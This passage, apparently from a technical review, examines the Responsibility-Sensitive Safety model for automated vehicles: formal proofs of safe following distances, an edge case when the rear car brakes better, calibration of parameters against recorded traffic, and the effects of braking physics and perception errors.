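- If the rear car braked now at its guaranteed rate and the front car braked now as hard as it can, the rear car would stop behind the place where the front car stops.

The earlier worked example illustrates the invariant. Both cars travel at 25 metres per second, 40.5 metres apart. The rear car brakes at 0.6g and the front car at 1g. If both brake at once, the rear car stops about 19 metres short of the front car. If the rear car instead accelerates for half a second before it brakes, it uses up those 19 metres and stops just as it reaches the front car, so the invariant still holds but with no margin.

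The proof then has two cases. When the gap is safe, the safe-distance formula guarantees that the invariant will still hold after one more period of free driving, whatever the two cars do. When the gap is not safe, the rear car brakes, and the invariant already guarantees that braking is enough. A known procedure can decide statements of this type, so a computer could in theory finish the remaining algebra unaided, but it would take too long. Strauss and Mitsch therefore split the problem by hand into smaller inequalities.

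They also proved that the distance is minimal, meaning that if the cars start even slightly closer together, some behaviour within the limits ends in a collision. In the worked example, a gap one metre too short could end with the rear car hitting the stationary front car at about 12 km/h. Anyone who thinks that RSS keeps cars too far apart therefore has to challenge its assumptions or parameter values.

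A second pair of theorems establishes safety and minimality for two cars driving towards each other. The proof covers slightly less than the RSS paper, because Strauss and Mitsch's formula uses the same guaranteed braking for both cars, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car on the correct side of the road brake more gently than the one driving the wrong way.

These theorems prove that two cars in a single lane cannot collide if they meet all the model's conditions, so no critic will find a counterexample. But the theorems concern idealised cars, which achieve exactly the chosen acceleration and measure the gap precisely. Strauss and Mitsch note that even adding tyre friction would require harder mathematics. They also translated the model into Python in a way that preserves the safety proof, on the simplifying assumption that the computer stores numbers with perfect precision.

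A theorem prover also checks only what someone types into it. In the printed paper, the safe-distance formula lacks the square of the response time in one term, the invariant has the rear car's speed where it needs the front car's, and the rule for the front car is missing a minus sign. As printed, that rule would force a moving front car to speed up sharply whenever the gap became unsafe, which would make the theorem much weaker. The appendix describes the correct conditions in words, so these are probably typing errors, but a sceptic would still want to see the KeYmaera X files.

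Strauss and Mitsch left the lateral distance unproved. Along the lane, a car has to stop and change gear before it reverses, so they could treat following and head-on driving as separate problems. A car can drift left and then right without stopping, so their method does not carry over easily to lateral motion. The other proofs described below also leave the lateral distance unproved, because they either assume that cars keep to their lanes or record only which lanes a car occupies during a lane change. In all of this work, the definition of a careless cut-in still depends on Mobileye's handwritten argument.

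### When the rear car has the better brakes

In 2019, Koopman and colleagues had already found the problem that arises without Hasuo's "crucial" assumption. They noticed it while calculating safe distances for many combinations of braking ability and modelling them in software.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second and the rear car has a response time of half a second, during which it may accelerate at up to 0.3g. The rear car can brake at 1g, the front car at only 0.3g. The rear car needs about 49 metres to stop, including its response time, and the front car needs about 106 metres. The rear car will stop long before the front car does, so the original formula gives a negative number, which it rounds up to a safe distance of 0 metres.

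Yet with a gap of 0 metres the cars collide almost at once. The front car starts braking half a second before the rear car does, and the rear car may be speeding up during that time. In the calculation, the rear car passes into the front car and then drops back out as its better brakes take effect. The formula misses the collision because it compares only the cars' final positions.

Koopman and colleagues calculate the missing distance in two parts. The first is how much the gap shrinks during the response time:

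$$d_1 = (v_r - v_f)\rho + \frac{(a_{\max,\text{accel}} + a_{\max,\text{brake}})\rho^2}{2}$$

With these numbers, $d_1$ is 0.74 metres. At the end of the response time, the rear car is faster than the front car by

$$w = (v_r - v_f) + (a_{\max,\text{accel}} + a_{\max,\text{brake}})\rho$$

which comes to 2.9 metres per second. From then on, both cars are braking, and the gap keeps shrinking until their speeds are equal. The second part, after some simplification, is

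$$d_2 = \frac{w^2}{2(a_{\min,\text{brake}} - a_{\max,\text{brake}})}$$

The speeds become equal after another 0.43 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by another 0.63 metres. The cars therefore need a gap of 0.74 + 0.63, or about 1.4 metres. If the rear car has the better brakes and is moving faster than the front car at the end of the response time, Koopman and colleagues' extended formula uses the larger of this sum and the original distance.

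The edge case satisfies the second part of Strauss and Mitsch's invariant by more than 57 metres, but violates the first part because the rear car is no longer behind the front car. This does not contradict their proof, which assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum braking.

The extended formula has a gap of its own. It is correct only if both cars are still moving when their speeds become equal, and Koopman and colleagues do not state this condition. When the two braking rates are almost the same, the formula predicts that the speeds will match long after both cars have stopped, and the distance it gives is far too long. The table compares the two formulas, with the same speeds and response time as before:

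| Front car's maximum braking | Rear car's guaranteed braking | Original formula | Extended formula | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g | 0.6g | 40.5 m | 40.5 m | 40.5 m |
| 0.3g | 1g | 0 m | 1.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.7g | 1g | 3.1 m | 5.3 m | 5.3 m |
| 0.59g | 0.6g | 18.4 m | 98 m | 18.4 m |

The error in the last row makes a car too cautious, not dangerous, and it doesn't affect any of the distances that Koopman and colleagues published. But a correction worked out by hand can contain the same kind of oversight as the original.

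Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do state the missing condition in the October 2018 version of the RSS paper, which Koopman and colleagues cite. It appears partway through their proof, but not in the definition of safe distance or in the lemma that gives the formula, so an engineer who copied the formula without reading the proof would not know about it. An earlier version of the paper did not need the condition, because both cars braked at the same rate. With equal rates, the difference between their speeds stays constant after the response time until one of them stops, so the gap cannot shrink and then grow again. The edge case became possible when the paper gave the two cars separate braking rates.

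The edge case is therefore an error in how the formula is stated, not a counterexample to the theorem. It never arises with the usual parameters, which allow the front car to brake harder than the rear car has to. It could arise if a designer tried to shorten the gap by using the actual braking ability of the vehicle ahead, such as a heavily loaded lorry. Koopman and colleagues' proposal to divide driving conditions into many small sets with separate braking limits produces such combinations. In the first example, the rear car would never be more than about 3 metres per second faster than the front car, so the impact would be slight, although at motorway speed. A check that rejects unsuitable parameter values would prevent the edge case.

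Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time, paid for the 2019 study and employed one of its three authors, Jack Weast. The other two worked for Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company. The study describes the problem as beyond the scope of the original analysis, which is mild but accurate, given the condition in the proof. All three published the flaw despite Intel's funding, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

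### A whole lane of cars

The proofs above involve two cars. Mobileye also makes a broader "utopia" claim that nobody crashes if every road user follows the rules. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used another theorem prover, Isabelle, to check a version of this claim for two or more cars in a lane.

Crisafulli and colleagues proved that if every car uses the RSS strategy, no two of them collide. They model each car as a separate process that runs alongside the others. An imaginary referee, which they call a demon, repeatedly picks a length of time shorter than the reaction time and takes a snapshot of every car's position, speed and acceleration. Each car's driving strategy then determines which accelerations are permitted, and the car takes any one of them and holds it until the next snapshot. Because the referee can pick any such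 interval, the proof does not depend on how often a car's computer updates.

They state their assumptions unusually clearly. Every car knows the exact state of every other car, and nothing except the chosen acceleration affects its motion. No car mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle. All the cars follow the same strategy, have the same limits on acceleration and braking, and stay in their lanes. Even one human driver on the road breaks the assumption of a shared strategy, so the theorem gives no direct assurance about the roads on which AVs now drive. It does show that the rules for following another car contain no hidden conflict that would make cars obeying them crash into one another.

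Crisafulli and colleagues write that their work also corrects and generalises Mobileye's handwritten analysis and allows shorter distances for the same level of safety. This is consistent with Strauss and Mitsch's proof that the distance is minimal for the original strategy, because a shorter distance has to come from changing the strategy.

### What the rules permit

A set of rules can prevent collisions and still allow behaviour that most people would condemn. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated part of RSS into a logic of obligations to look for such behaviour. Ordinary logic is poorly suited to this because a necessarily true statement is always true, but a driver who ought to give way may fail to do so.

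The logic represents the future as a branching tree. Each path is one way events could unfold, and each has a value. At every moment a driver chooses an action, which rules out some paths. Which of the remaining paths occurs depends on what everyone else does. One action is better than another if it leads to better results whatever the others do, and an action is optimal if no other action is better. A driver is obliged to bring something about if every optimal action would guarantee it. A driver is permitted to do something if there is no obligation to prevent it.

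Even simple rules turned out to have more than one meaning. "Do not hit someone from behind" could require a car to guarantee that no such collision happens. This obligation disappears once a crash is unavoidable, because no action can satisfy it. It is also hard to meet over a long period, since hardly any single action can guarantee the distant future. The rule could instead require only that the car not deliberately cause the collision, which is a much weaker demand.

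The rule on right of way was harder to translate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote it as a duty never to proceed unless everyone else has given way. They then considered a car that slides into a junction on a wet road. Because it cannot stop, it could fulfil the duty only by making everyone else give way, which it has no power to do. They replaced this with a duty not to proceed without right of way, plus a duty on the whole group of drivers to let somebody go, since otherwise the traffic would never move. They left out the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding crashes because they found them too vague to translate.

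Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main criticism concerns accidents between other people. RSS has a car check its distance from each neighbour separately, and the car is not responsible for what happens between two of its neighbours. In one example, a driver brakes repeatedly, the car behind has to brake as well, and a third car hits that second car from behind. In another, a driver suddenly crosses two lanes, and a startled neighbour swerves into someone else.

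The derivation is short. Let φ mean that two other cars have an accident of this kind, and let D mean that our car deliberately brings something about, when it could have done otherwise. Then Dφ means that the car facilitates the accident, and D¬Dφ means that it refrains from doing so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read RSS as allowing a car to refrain from refraining, which they write as D¬D¬Dφ. But in this logic

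$$D\neg D\neg D\varphi \equiv D\varphi$$

so refraining from refraining is the same as doing. They conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between others, and that Mobileye needs to refine it.

The conclusion is right, but the formula makes the logic look more important to it than it is. RSS has no rule against facilitating other people's accidents, and this logic permits anything the rules do not forbid. The formula also fits the examples badly, because D applies only if the car's action guarantees the accident whatever anyone else does. A driver who brakes repeatedly does not guarantee a crash behind, because the third driver could have kept a proper distance. On a broad reading, the fifth RSS rule, on avoiding crashes, could also cover other people's accidents, but it is one of the rules Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out.

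The braking example is more damaging than the derivation. Under RSS, a car may brake any number of times, as long as it never brakes harder than the assumed maximum. If the third car hits the second, the third car is responsible under RSS and the first is not. Many people would partly blame a driver who kept braking for no reason. If the first car is an AV, then it is blameless under RSS but not by common sense, which is the kind of case Shashua asked critics to find in 2017. The example does not refute the claim that cars never collide if they all obey the rules, because the third driver broke them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already conceded something similar about the car that swerves at the last moment.

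Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the same logic to study what a car is obliged to do after it has broken a rule. They show that a driver who ought to do something by the next moment can lose that obligation by making a poor choice in the meantime, because the best actions then available may be different. They wrote a program that checks which obligations a given controller has, and tried it on a motorway-driving controller from the research literature.

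### Turning across oncoming traffic

A proof about following another car does not cover junctions, where cars' paths cross. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) cite a test in which a simulated car behaved dangerously at a junction although an RSS software library was supervising it. They attribute this to the library using essentially the following-distance rule. Their group, which includes Hasuo, set out to have a computer find the missing rule and prove it.

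Haydon and colleagues studied one manoeuvre, in which a car turns across the path of a single oncoming car while both have a green light. The response to danger is to brake as hard as possible, and they looked for the combinations of position and speed from which this response is certain to be safe. They described each car with three small diagrams, for its position, its speed and its reaction timer, and used software to combine the six. They counted it as a collision if both cars were at the same time in the area where their paths cross, even if they didn't touch.

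The software works backwards from the forbidden situation, in which both cars are in the crossing area. It calculates what must be true one step earlier to rule that situation out, then one step before that, until it reaches the starting positions. The oncoming driver might speed up, slow down or keep a steady speed, so the model tracks the fastest and slowest cars that the assumptions allow. The calculation took a couple of minutes, with some simple hints from the researchers.

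Haydon and colleagues then tested the resulting condition on 2,916 starting situations, with the cars 5 to 45 metres from the centre of the crossing area and travelling at 3 to 18 metres per second. They simulated each situation with eight different accelerations for the oncoming car, making 23,328 runs. None of the 2,296 situations that met the condition led to a collision. Of the 620 that did not meet it, 558 led to a collision in at least one run and 62 did not.

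The simulator used the same assumptions as the proof, so no collisions could have occurred. Their absence shows that the software works as intended, but it is little evidence of what would happen at real junctions. The 62 false alarms are more informative because they suggest that the rule is not much stricter than it has to be. Some of them may not be false alarms, since eight accelerations cannot represent everything an oncoming driver might do. A tester who relied on simulation alone would have to happen to try the one rare behaviour that causes a crash, whereas the proof covers every behaviour between the two extremes.

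The condition applies to one turn, one oncoming car and one response. A car that could get clear by accelerating needs a separate condition, and so does every other layout. Hasuo sees this as steady progress, since a proved rule stays proved and researchers can keep adding to the collection. But the size of the collection is still a problem for Mobileye's promise that an AV following RSS can handle any scenario.

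### Rules that also reach a goal

Hasuo and others developed an extension called goal-aware RSS for cases where a car must reach a particular place as well as avoid collisions. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) explains it with the example of an AV that develops a fault and must stop at a particular point on the hard shoulder, two lanes away. If the AV only keeps its distance from the car ahead, it may never find a space to move across.

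The method divides the manoeuvre into four stages: matching speed with a space in the next lane, moving into that lane, moving onto the shoulder, and stopping at the right place. It then works backwards from the last stage. To stop in time, a car on the shoulder travelling at speed $v$ needs at least $v^2/(2a_{\min,\text{brake}})$ of road ahead, which is 50 metres at 20 m/s with braking of 4 m/s². That requirement becomes part of the previous stage's goal, and the method repeats this step back to the first stage. If the car meets the resulting condition at the start, the proof guarantees that it will reach the stopping place and keep its safe distances along the way.

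To guarantee arrival, goal-aware RSS assumes that the surrounding cars all travel at constant speed. It therefore loses ordinary RSS's protection against a car ahead that brakes hard without warning. Drivers who see a car trying to merge also often speed up or slow down, which violates the assumption.

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a fallback in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*. The AV follows the goal-aware rule while the other cars hold their speed. If one changes speed, the AV abandons the goal and uses the original RSS rule to avoid a collision. Eberhart and colleagues proved that the AV reaches its goal safely if the other cars hold their speed throughout, and that it still avoids a collision if they don't.

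### Proving a car safe when part of it is a black box

The same work addresses the vehicle claim, that a particular car obeys the rules. To avoid proving anything about complex driving software, Eberhart and colleagues use a form of safety envelope called the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which can be a neural network, normally drives the car. A much simpler baseline controller can only carry out the proper response. A decision module monitors the RSS condition, switches control to the baseline controller when the condition is about to fail, and switches it back once there is a comfortable margin. The safety proof involves only the baseline controller, the decision module and the physics of the car, so it holds whatever the advanced controller does within the car's physical limits.

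The timing of the handover is easy to get wrong. Kobayashi and colleagues modelled the pull-over manoeuvre in three layers using Event-B, a method in which software checks that each more detailed layer is consistent with the one above. The top layer describes only how the whole car must behave, the middle one adds the two controllers and the switch between them, and the bottom one adds the individual manoeuvres. They worked out when to switch while trying to prove the middle layer correct. For the final stage of the manoeuvre, the decision module must check two control cycles ahead, assuming that the advanced controller accelerates as hard as it can in both. If the car might then have too little road left to stop, the baseline controller must take over immediately.

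The proof would apply to a real car built this way only if its brakes and sensors met the conditions that the RSS guarantee already assumes. Neither Eberhart and colleagues nor Kobayashi and colleagues studied Mobileye's own software, so their proofs show that such a car is possible but don't establish that Mobileye has built one.

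## Checking RSS against physics and measured traffic

The proofs of the safe distance assume certain braking limits. A reviewer can accept the proofs and still doubt that real cars stay within those limits, or that traffic could move if every AV kept the required gaps. Reviewers need measurements of tyres, brakes and ordinary driving to settle these doubts.

### Why braking limits vary

A car can slow down only as hard as its tyres grip the road. Koopman and colleagues begin with the standard relation from mechanics, in which the greatest friction force is the coefficient of friction, written $f$ here, times the force pressing the tyres onto the road. On a flat road, this limits braking to $f$ times g. On a downhill slope the tyres press less firmly on the road and gravity pulls the car forward, so at an angle θ the limit is

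$$a = g\,(f\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car heading down a one-in-ten slope can't slow down at all, so no following distance is long enough.

Bends also weaken braking, because the tyres need some of their grip to turn the car. If the tyres can provide 7 m/s² in total, a car rounding a bend with a radius of 125 metres at 25 metres per second needs 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Since the turning and braking forces act at right angles, about 4.9 m/s² remains for braking.

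The state of the car also affects braking. Koopman and colleagues list overheated brakes, brakes wet from a puddle, cold or worn tyres and damaged brake parts. An average friction figure for the road is little help, because braking depends on the surface under each tyre during the stop. In snow, a front car might brake hard on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

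The front car may also brake harder than expected. In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, a slide presentation for Intel and Mobileye, Weast calculated the braking deceleration of six car models from published stopping distances. The results ranged from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s², or about 1.3g, for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. All six cars can exceed 8 m/s², which is a common choice for the front car's maximum and the one Hasuo quotes.

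With Hasuo's values, a car following at 25 metres per second keeps a 50.4-metre gap, but behind the Porsche it would need about 64.6 metres. In the worst case, it would hit the stationary Porsche at about 38 km/h, unless it braked harder than the 4 m/s² the rule requires.

### From 40 metres to 700

Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap for many combinations of braking limits. The table shows some of their results, in metres. The speeds (25 metres per second), response time and acceleration are the same as in the earlier worked example.

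| Front car's maximum braking | Rear car sure of 0.05g | 0.1g | 0.3g | 0.6g | 1g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3g | 621.0 | 263.8 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5g | 663.5 | 306.3 | 68.2 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| 1g | 695.3 | 338.2 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| No limit | 727.2 | 370.0 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

The required gap is about 40 metres on a good surface. It rises to nearly 700 metres, or 28 seconds of driving, if the rear car might be on ice while the front car can still brake at 1g. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,980 cars an hour at the shorter gap and about 130 at the longer one.

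The 695-metre figure fits a road with patches of ice, because the rear car first accelerates at 0.3g, which it could not do on ice, and then brakes at 0.05g, far below what it could do on a dry road. If the rear car were on ice throughout and could accelerate at only 0.05g, the gap would be about 630 metres, which is still impractical.

Driving slowly helps much more. At 20 km/h, the same worst case with patchy ice needs about 52 metres. Koopman and colleagues suggest that developers could start with vehicles that stay below this speed in a wide range of conditions and allow higher speeds as they learn to handle each condition safely.

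Even the longest gap in the table does not cover every situation. In one of their examples, the front car slides down one side of an icy valley and up the other, then slides backwards into the car behind. Braking limits chosen to cover such events would make an AV useless on a summer day, while limits chosen for summer would be dangerous on ice. No single set of values avoids this trade-off between safety and permissiveness.

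### Dividing the operating conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose splitting an AV's ODD into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover any hill with patches of ice. Each region has its own braking limits, and the proof of the safe distance holds within those limits. The car switches between regions as its estimate of the conditions changes. If something forces it outside all of them, it responds defensively, usually by stopping.

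Engineers could then use a track to test the worst case in each region. They could also concentrate on common conditions and leave very cautious limits for rare ones. Koopman and colleagues recommend creating a separate region only if it would shorten the gap in a common situation and the car can tell when it is in that region. To tell, a car might, for example, have to apply its brakes occasionally to check them.

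The choice of region can depend on what is likely as well as what the sensors detect. A car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather would switch to the limits for ice before detecting any. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would slow sharply in case a child followed.

Under the proposal, the proof holds only if the car has recognised the right region. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this and regard separating the provable part from the uncertain part as an advantage. But a mistake in the uncertain part can be fatal. For example, a car might use the 40.5-metre gap for a dry road when it is about to brake on ice at 0.05g. If the front car stops at 1g, the rear car could hit it at about 91 km/h, slightly faster than it was going when the emergency began.

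Conditions can also change while the car is braking to a stop, after it has chosen its gap. Koopman and colleagues call this especially challenging and left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

### How closely people follow

Most drivers do not calculate a worst case, and traffic recordings show how far their habits differ from RSS. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses formal logic to define the dangerous situations listed in an international standard for testing AVs, with RSS as the measure of danger. The researchers tried their definitions on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

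They chose parameters that roughly reproduce a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. With these parameters, they found 99,656 pairs of cars that were dangerously close at some point. In 32,398 of these pairs, the cars were at a safe distance for at least 0.6 seconds before the danger arose. In 28,881 of those, the danger then lasted at least 0.6 seconds. A car can belong to several pairs, so these counts do not measure the share of drivers who break the RSS distance.

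Other measures of danger give far lower counts. One is time to collision, which divides the gap by the speed at which it is closing. An earlier method based on it found 144 dangerous cut-ins and 22 dangerous decelerations in the highD recordings, compared with 9,364 and 26,008 using RSS. The methods define the manoeuvres differently, which may account for some of the difference. But a method based on time to collision also does not count two cars travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed, because the gap is not closing, whereas RSS classes them as dangerous.

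Ahn and Kim, in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* (2022), used the same recordings, which contain no accidents. They trained a neural network on the traffic and used it to derive a formula for the distance between cars. They report that the RSS distance was 10 to 30 metres longer than the real gaps, and conclude that RSS sacrifices too much traffic flow for safety.

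Part of their comparison is wrong. With their stated parameters, the RSS formula gives 64.2 metres for two cars at 120 km/h, but their table lists 70.9 metres, and its other entries are also 6.7 metres too long. Their own formula gives 61 metres, so correcting the error reduces the difference between the two formulas at equal speeds from about 10 metres to about 3.

Ahn and Kim's formula is also less new than it looks. When both cars travel at the same steady speed, it gives a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h plus one, which is almost exactly the German rule of thumb. They consider the formula safe because it fits traffic in which nobody crashed. But a gap that is long enough in ordinary traffic may be too short when the front car makes an emergency stop.

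Nearly 100,000 violations without a crash do not refute RSS, because drivers rarely brake as hard as the formula allows for. The violations do show that an AV using these values would often leave more room than the drivers around it, who may then move into the gap.

### Fitting the parameters to recorded driving

Several groups have tried to derive RSS values from recordings instead of assuming them. In 2021, Naumann, Wirth and colleagues, including Weast, analysed the parameters for car-following on German motorways. Ahn and Kim summarise that work as a method for finding reasonable values from physical limits. Königshof, Oboril and colleagues analysed overtaking in *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (2022).

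*AV Safety Metrics* (Elli, 2021) describes a similar exercise that Intel carried out with data from Los Angeles. Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021) published the method in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*. The recordings covered three hours at two freeway sites and more than 30,000 vehicles. Elli classed a case of car-following as safety-critical if it involved braking at 4 m/s² or more, and only 0.15 per cent of cases did.

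For the other cases, a search program looked for the parameters that brought the RSS distance as close as possible to the real gaps while keeping it at least as long as the gaps in the safety-critical cases. The best fit had a response time of 1.92 seconds. Elli then replaced this with 0.5 seconds, the assumed response time of an AV, which shortens the required gap by at least 35 metres at a speed of 25 metres per second.

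The fitted response time doesn't measure how quickly drivers react, because very different parameters can produce almost the same gap in steady traffic. At 25 metres per second, a two-second response time with no acceleration and equal brakes gives 50 metres, while Hasuo's values, with a response time of only 0.3 seconds, give 50.4 metres. The two sets of parameters would be hard to tell apart using recordings of cars following at that speed, but they imply different gaps when the front car is much slower. Fitting also turns existing habits into the standard, so if drivers in the recordings follow too closely without having to brake hard, the fitted distance will also be too short.

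Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its open-source RSS library, describes the parameter values as "open for discussion/regulation" and suggests starting values. The table compares these starting values with values from other studies, for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second. The last column gives the traffic a lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

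| Values from | Response time | Rear car's acceleration | Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car's maximum braking | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman and colleagues | 0.5 s | 2.9 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² | 40.5 m | 1,980 |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42.2 m | 1,910 |
| Ahn and Kim | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 49.0 m | 1,670 |
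| Hasuo | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 50.4 m | 1,620 |
| Intel | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 89.2 m | 960 |

Intel's gap is more than twice as long as the first, although Intel carried out or paid for the work behind both. Intel suggests a response time of two seconds for a human driver, which would raise the gap to about 146 metres.

Much of the difference comes from assuming that the rear car accelerates until it reacts. In an example from Intel's documentation, two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, a speed at which the customary following distance in Germany is 25 metres. With a two-second response time, RSS requires 40 metres if the rear car holds its speed and about 80 metres if it may accelerate at 4 m/s².

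The sideways values have a different origin. Intel considered cars 2 metres wide in the middle of lanes 3 metres wide. If the rules let neighbouring cars accelerate sideways as hard as they physically can, they could never pass each other. Intel therefore suggested a limit of 0.2 m/s², which is just low enough for them to pass. Because this figure was chosen to make the rule usable, it is not evidence of how sharply drivers swerve. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses 1.5 m/s² for the same quantity.

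### Effects on traffic flow

Mattas and colleagues simulated a motorway in 2019 to measure how RSS affects traffic. According to Koopman and colleagues, they compared RSS with human driving under various parameter values. Ahn and Kim report their finding that RSS made adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead, safer but could reduce traffic flow. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) also concluded that the long gaps RSS requires harm efficiency. At junctions without traffic lights, the order in which cars cross matters more, according to *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019). That paper also rates the original RSS as unsatisfactory for efficiency.

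Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, measured the trade-off between safety and efficiency. They took 6,146 cases of car-following on Shanghai freeways, including 223 near-crashes, and replaced the human driver with automated controllers that used RSS. RSS made at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes less severe. They also found the original rule overly conservative, so they changed the formula to use the car's most recent acceleration instead of the maximum possible, and added a small gap for stationary cars. The modified rule gave higher average speeds and shorter gaps. With one of the controllers, it raised the average minimum time to collision in most of the near-crashes from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

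This is good evidence that RSS would help in the emergencies drivers actually face, though up to a fifth of the near-crashes did not become less severe. The study was not fully independent, since Hassanin and colleagues included a researcher from Intel Labs. The modification also no longer covers the full worst case, because a car that was holding its speed a moment ago may now be accelerating. Intel considered a similar change to its library but rejected it, partly because a car can speed up unintentionally, for instance downhill.

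Mobileye disputes that safety has to reduce traffic flow. *Vision Zero* (2019), which the company lists among its papers on RSS, adapts the model to driver-assistance systems by changing the original braking pattern, which suited a robotic driver. According to its full title, the variant eliminates accidents "without compromising traffic throughput". However, the formal guarantee applies only when all road users comply, and it covers the variant, so it does not refute the measurements of the original rule.

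### Errors in what the car perceives

Even with perfect brakes, a car can follow too closely if it measures speeds incorrectly. In Koopman and colleagues' example, the safe gap is 40.5 metres. If the AV measures the front car's speed as 27 metres per second when it is 25, it will calculate a safe gap of about 35.2 metres and follow about 5 metres too closely. The same error in measuring its own speed would change the calculated gap by about twice as much.

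No margin can cover every such error, because sensor error has no fixed maximum. Koopman and colleagues point out that any series of measurements has some small probability of being wildly wrong. Averaging more measurements lowers that probability, but a car that must react within a fraction of a second may not have time to collect enough. Koopman and colleagues therefore oppose treating a limit that only probably holds as a true worst case, since a proof that relies on it would hide the uncertainty.

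In *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*, a presentation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020) also note that the RSS promise leaves out sensor failure. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, propose a version that accounts for perception risk and adjusts its parameters to the situation. Intel researchers Elli and Weast (2021) acknowledge the problem too. Their survey of work on RSS, *Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*, includes methods for handling the uncertainty "inherent in perception systems".

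Delays have a similar effect. If some of the driving software runs outside the car, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, any network delay adds to the response time. In the 40.5-metre example, each extra tenth of a second lengthens the safe gap by about 4 metres.

### When braking is not enough

If an object suddenly appears in the lane, a car may be too close to stop but still able to steer around it. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed. At 25 metres per second, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 52 metres to stop. A car accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² moves 2 metres over in 0.9 seconds, which takes about 22 metres of road. Both distances leave out the response time.

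On its RSS page, Mobileye applies the fifth rule to this case and requires the swerve. In a more tentative presentation, Weast accepts an evasive manoeuvre as a proper response when there is space, adds that without space the car may have "no choice", and leaves open how AVs should respond.

RSS also limits sideways acceleration. Under Intel's suggested limit of 0.2 m/s², a car takes 4.5 seconds and about 112 metres of road to move 2 metres sideways, which is further than it needs to stop. A useful swerve therefore has to break the limit, and because neighbouring cars rely on that limit, the AV must first know that the next lane is clear. The ordinary safe-distance proof does not cover swerves, and Hasuo's survey of the field cites a separate paper on safe swerve manoeuvres.

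### Who should choose the values

Mobileye answers criticism of the parameter values by saying that regulators should choose them, country by country. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". As an example, Mobileye's *Driving Policy* says that Massachusetts and California have identical rules of the road but people there drive quite differently.

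This argument is reasonable for how much risk to accept but weaker for physical quantities, since a Porsche can brake just as hard in either state. In Arizona, the Institute of Automated Mobility's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* project sought the best values from existing recordings of American drivers. Mobileye is a member of the institute.

The standards body IEEE addressed part of the problem in IEEE 2846, published in 2022, although Mobileye's RSS page still lists it as forthcoming. The standard sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model must include in a given scenario, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not fix the values, so two developers could both follow it and keep very different distances. Ciuffo and colleagues saw a case for leaving the values open, because fixed values could hold back innovation and regulators would want to amend them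 as technology improves.

### Whether adjustable values make RSS harder to refute

Until the parameter values are fixed, a critic who finds a dangerous gap has refuted only one set of them, because Mobileye can keep the formula and change the values.

The definition of the front car's maximum braking also protects the model. RSS forbids the front car to brake harder than this limit, so the limit is a rule as well as a prediction. Suppose a regulator sets it at 8 m/s², and a Porsche driver brakes at 12 m/s² to avoid a child. An AV following at exactly the RSS distance makes its proper response but still hits the Porsche. Under RSS the AV is not responsible, though many people would say it was following too closely. The fifth rule might excuse the Porsche driver for braking so hard, but it would not make the AV responsible. This scenario also meets Mobileye's 2017 test. Intel comes close to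 conceding the point in its documentation, where it questions whether it would be acceptable to limit braking to less than a car can physically achieve.

Once a developer states its values and its ODD, the claim becomes much easier to test. A reviewer can refute it by finding one ordinary car that brakes harder than the stated maximum, or one road within the ODD where the AV cannot reach its guaranteed braking. Weast's six cars already rule out 8 m/s² as a physical maximum.

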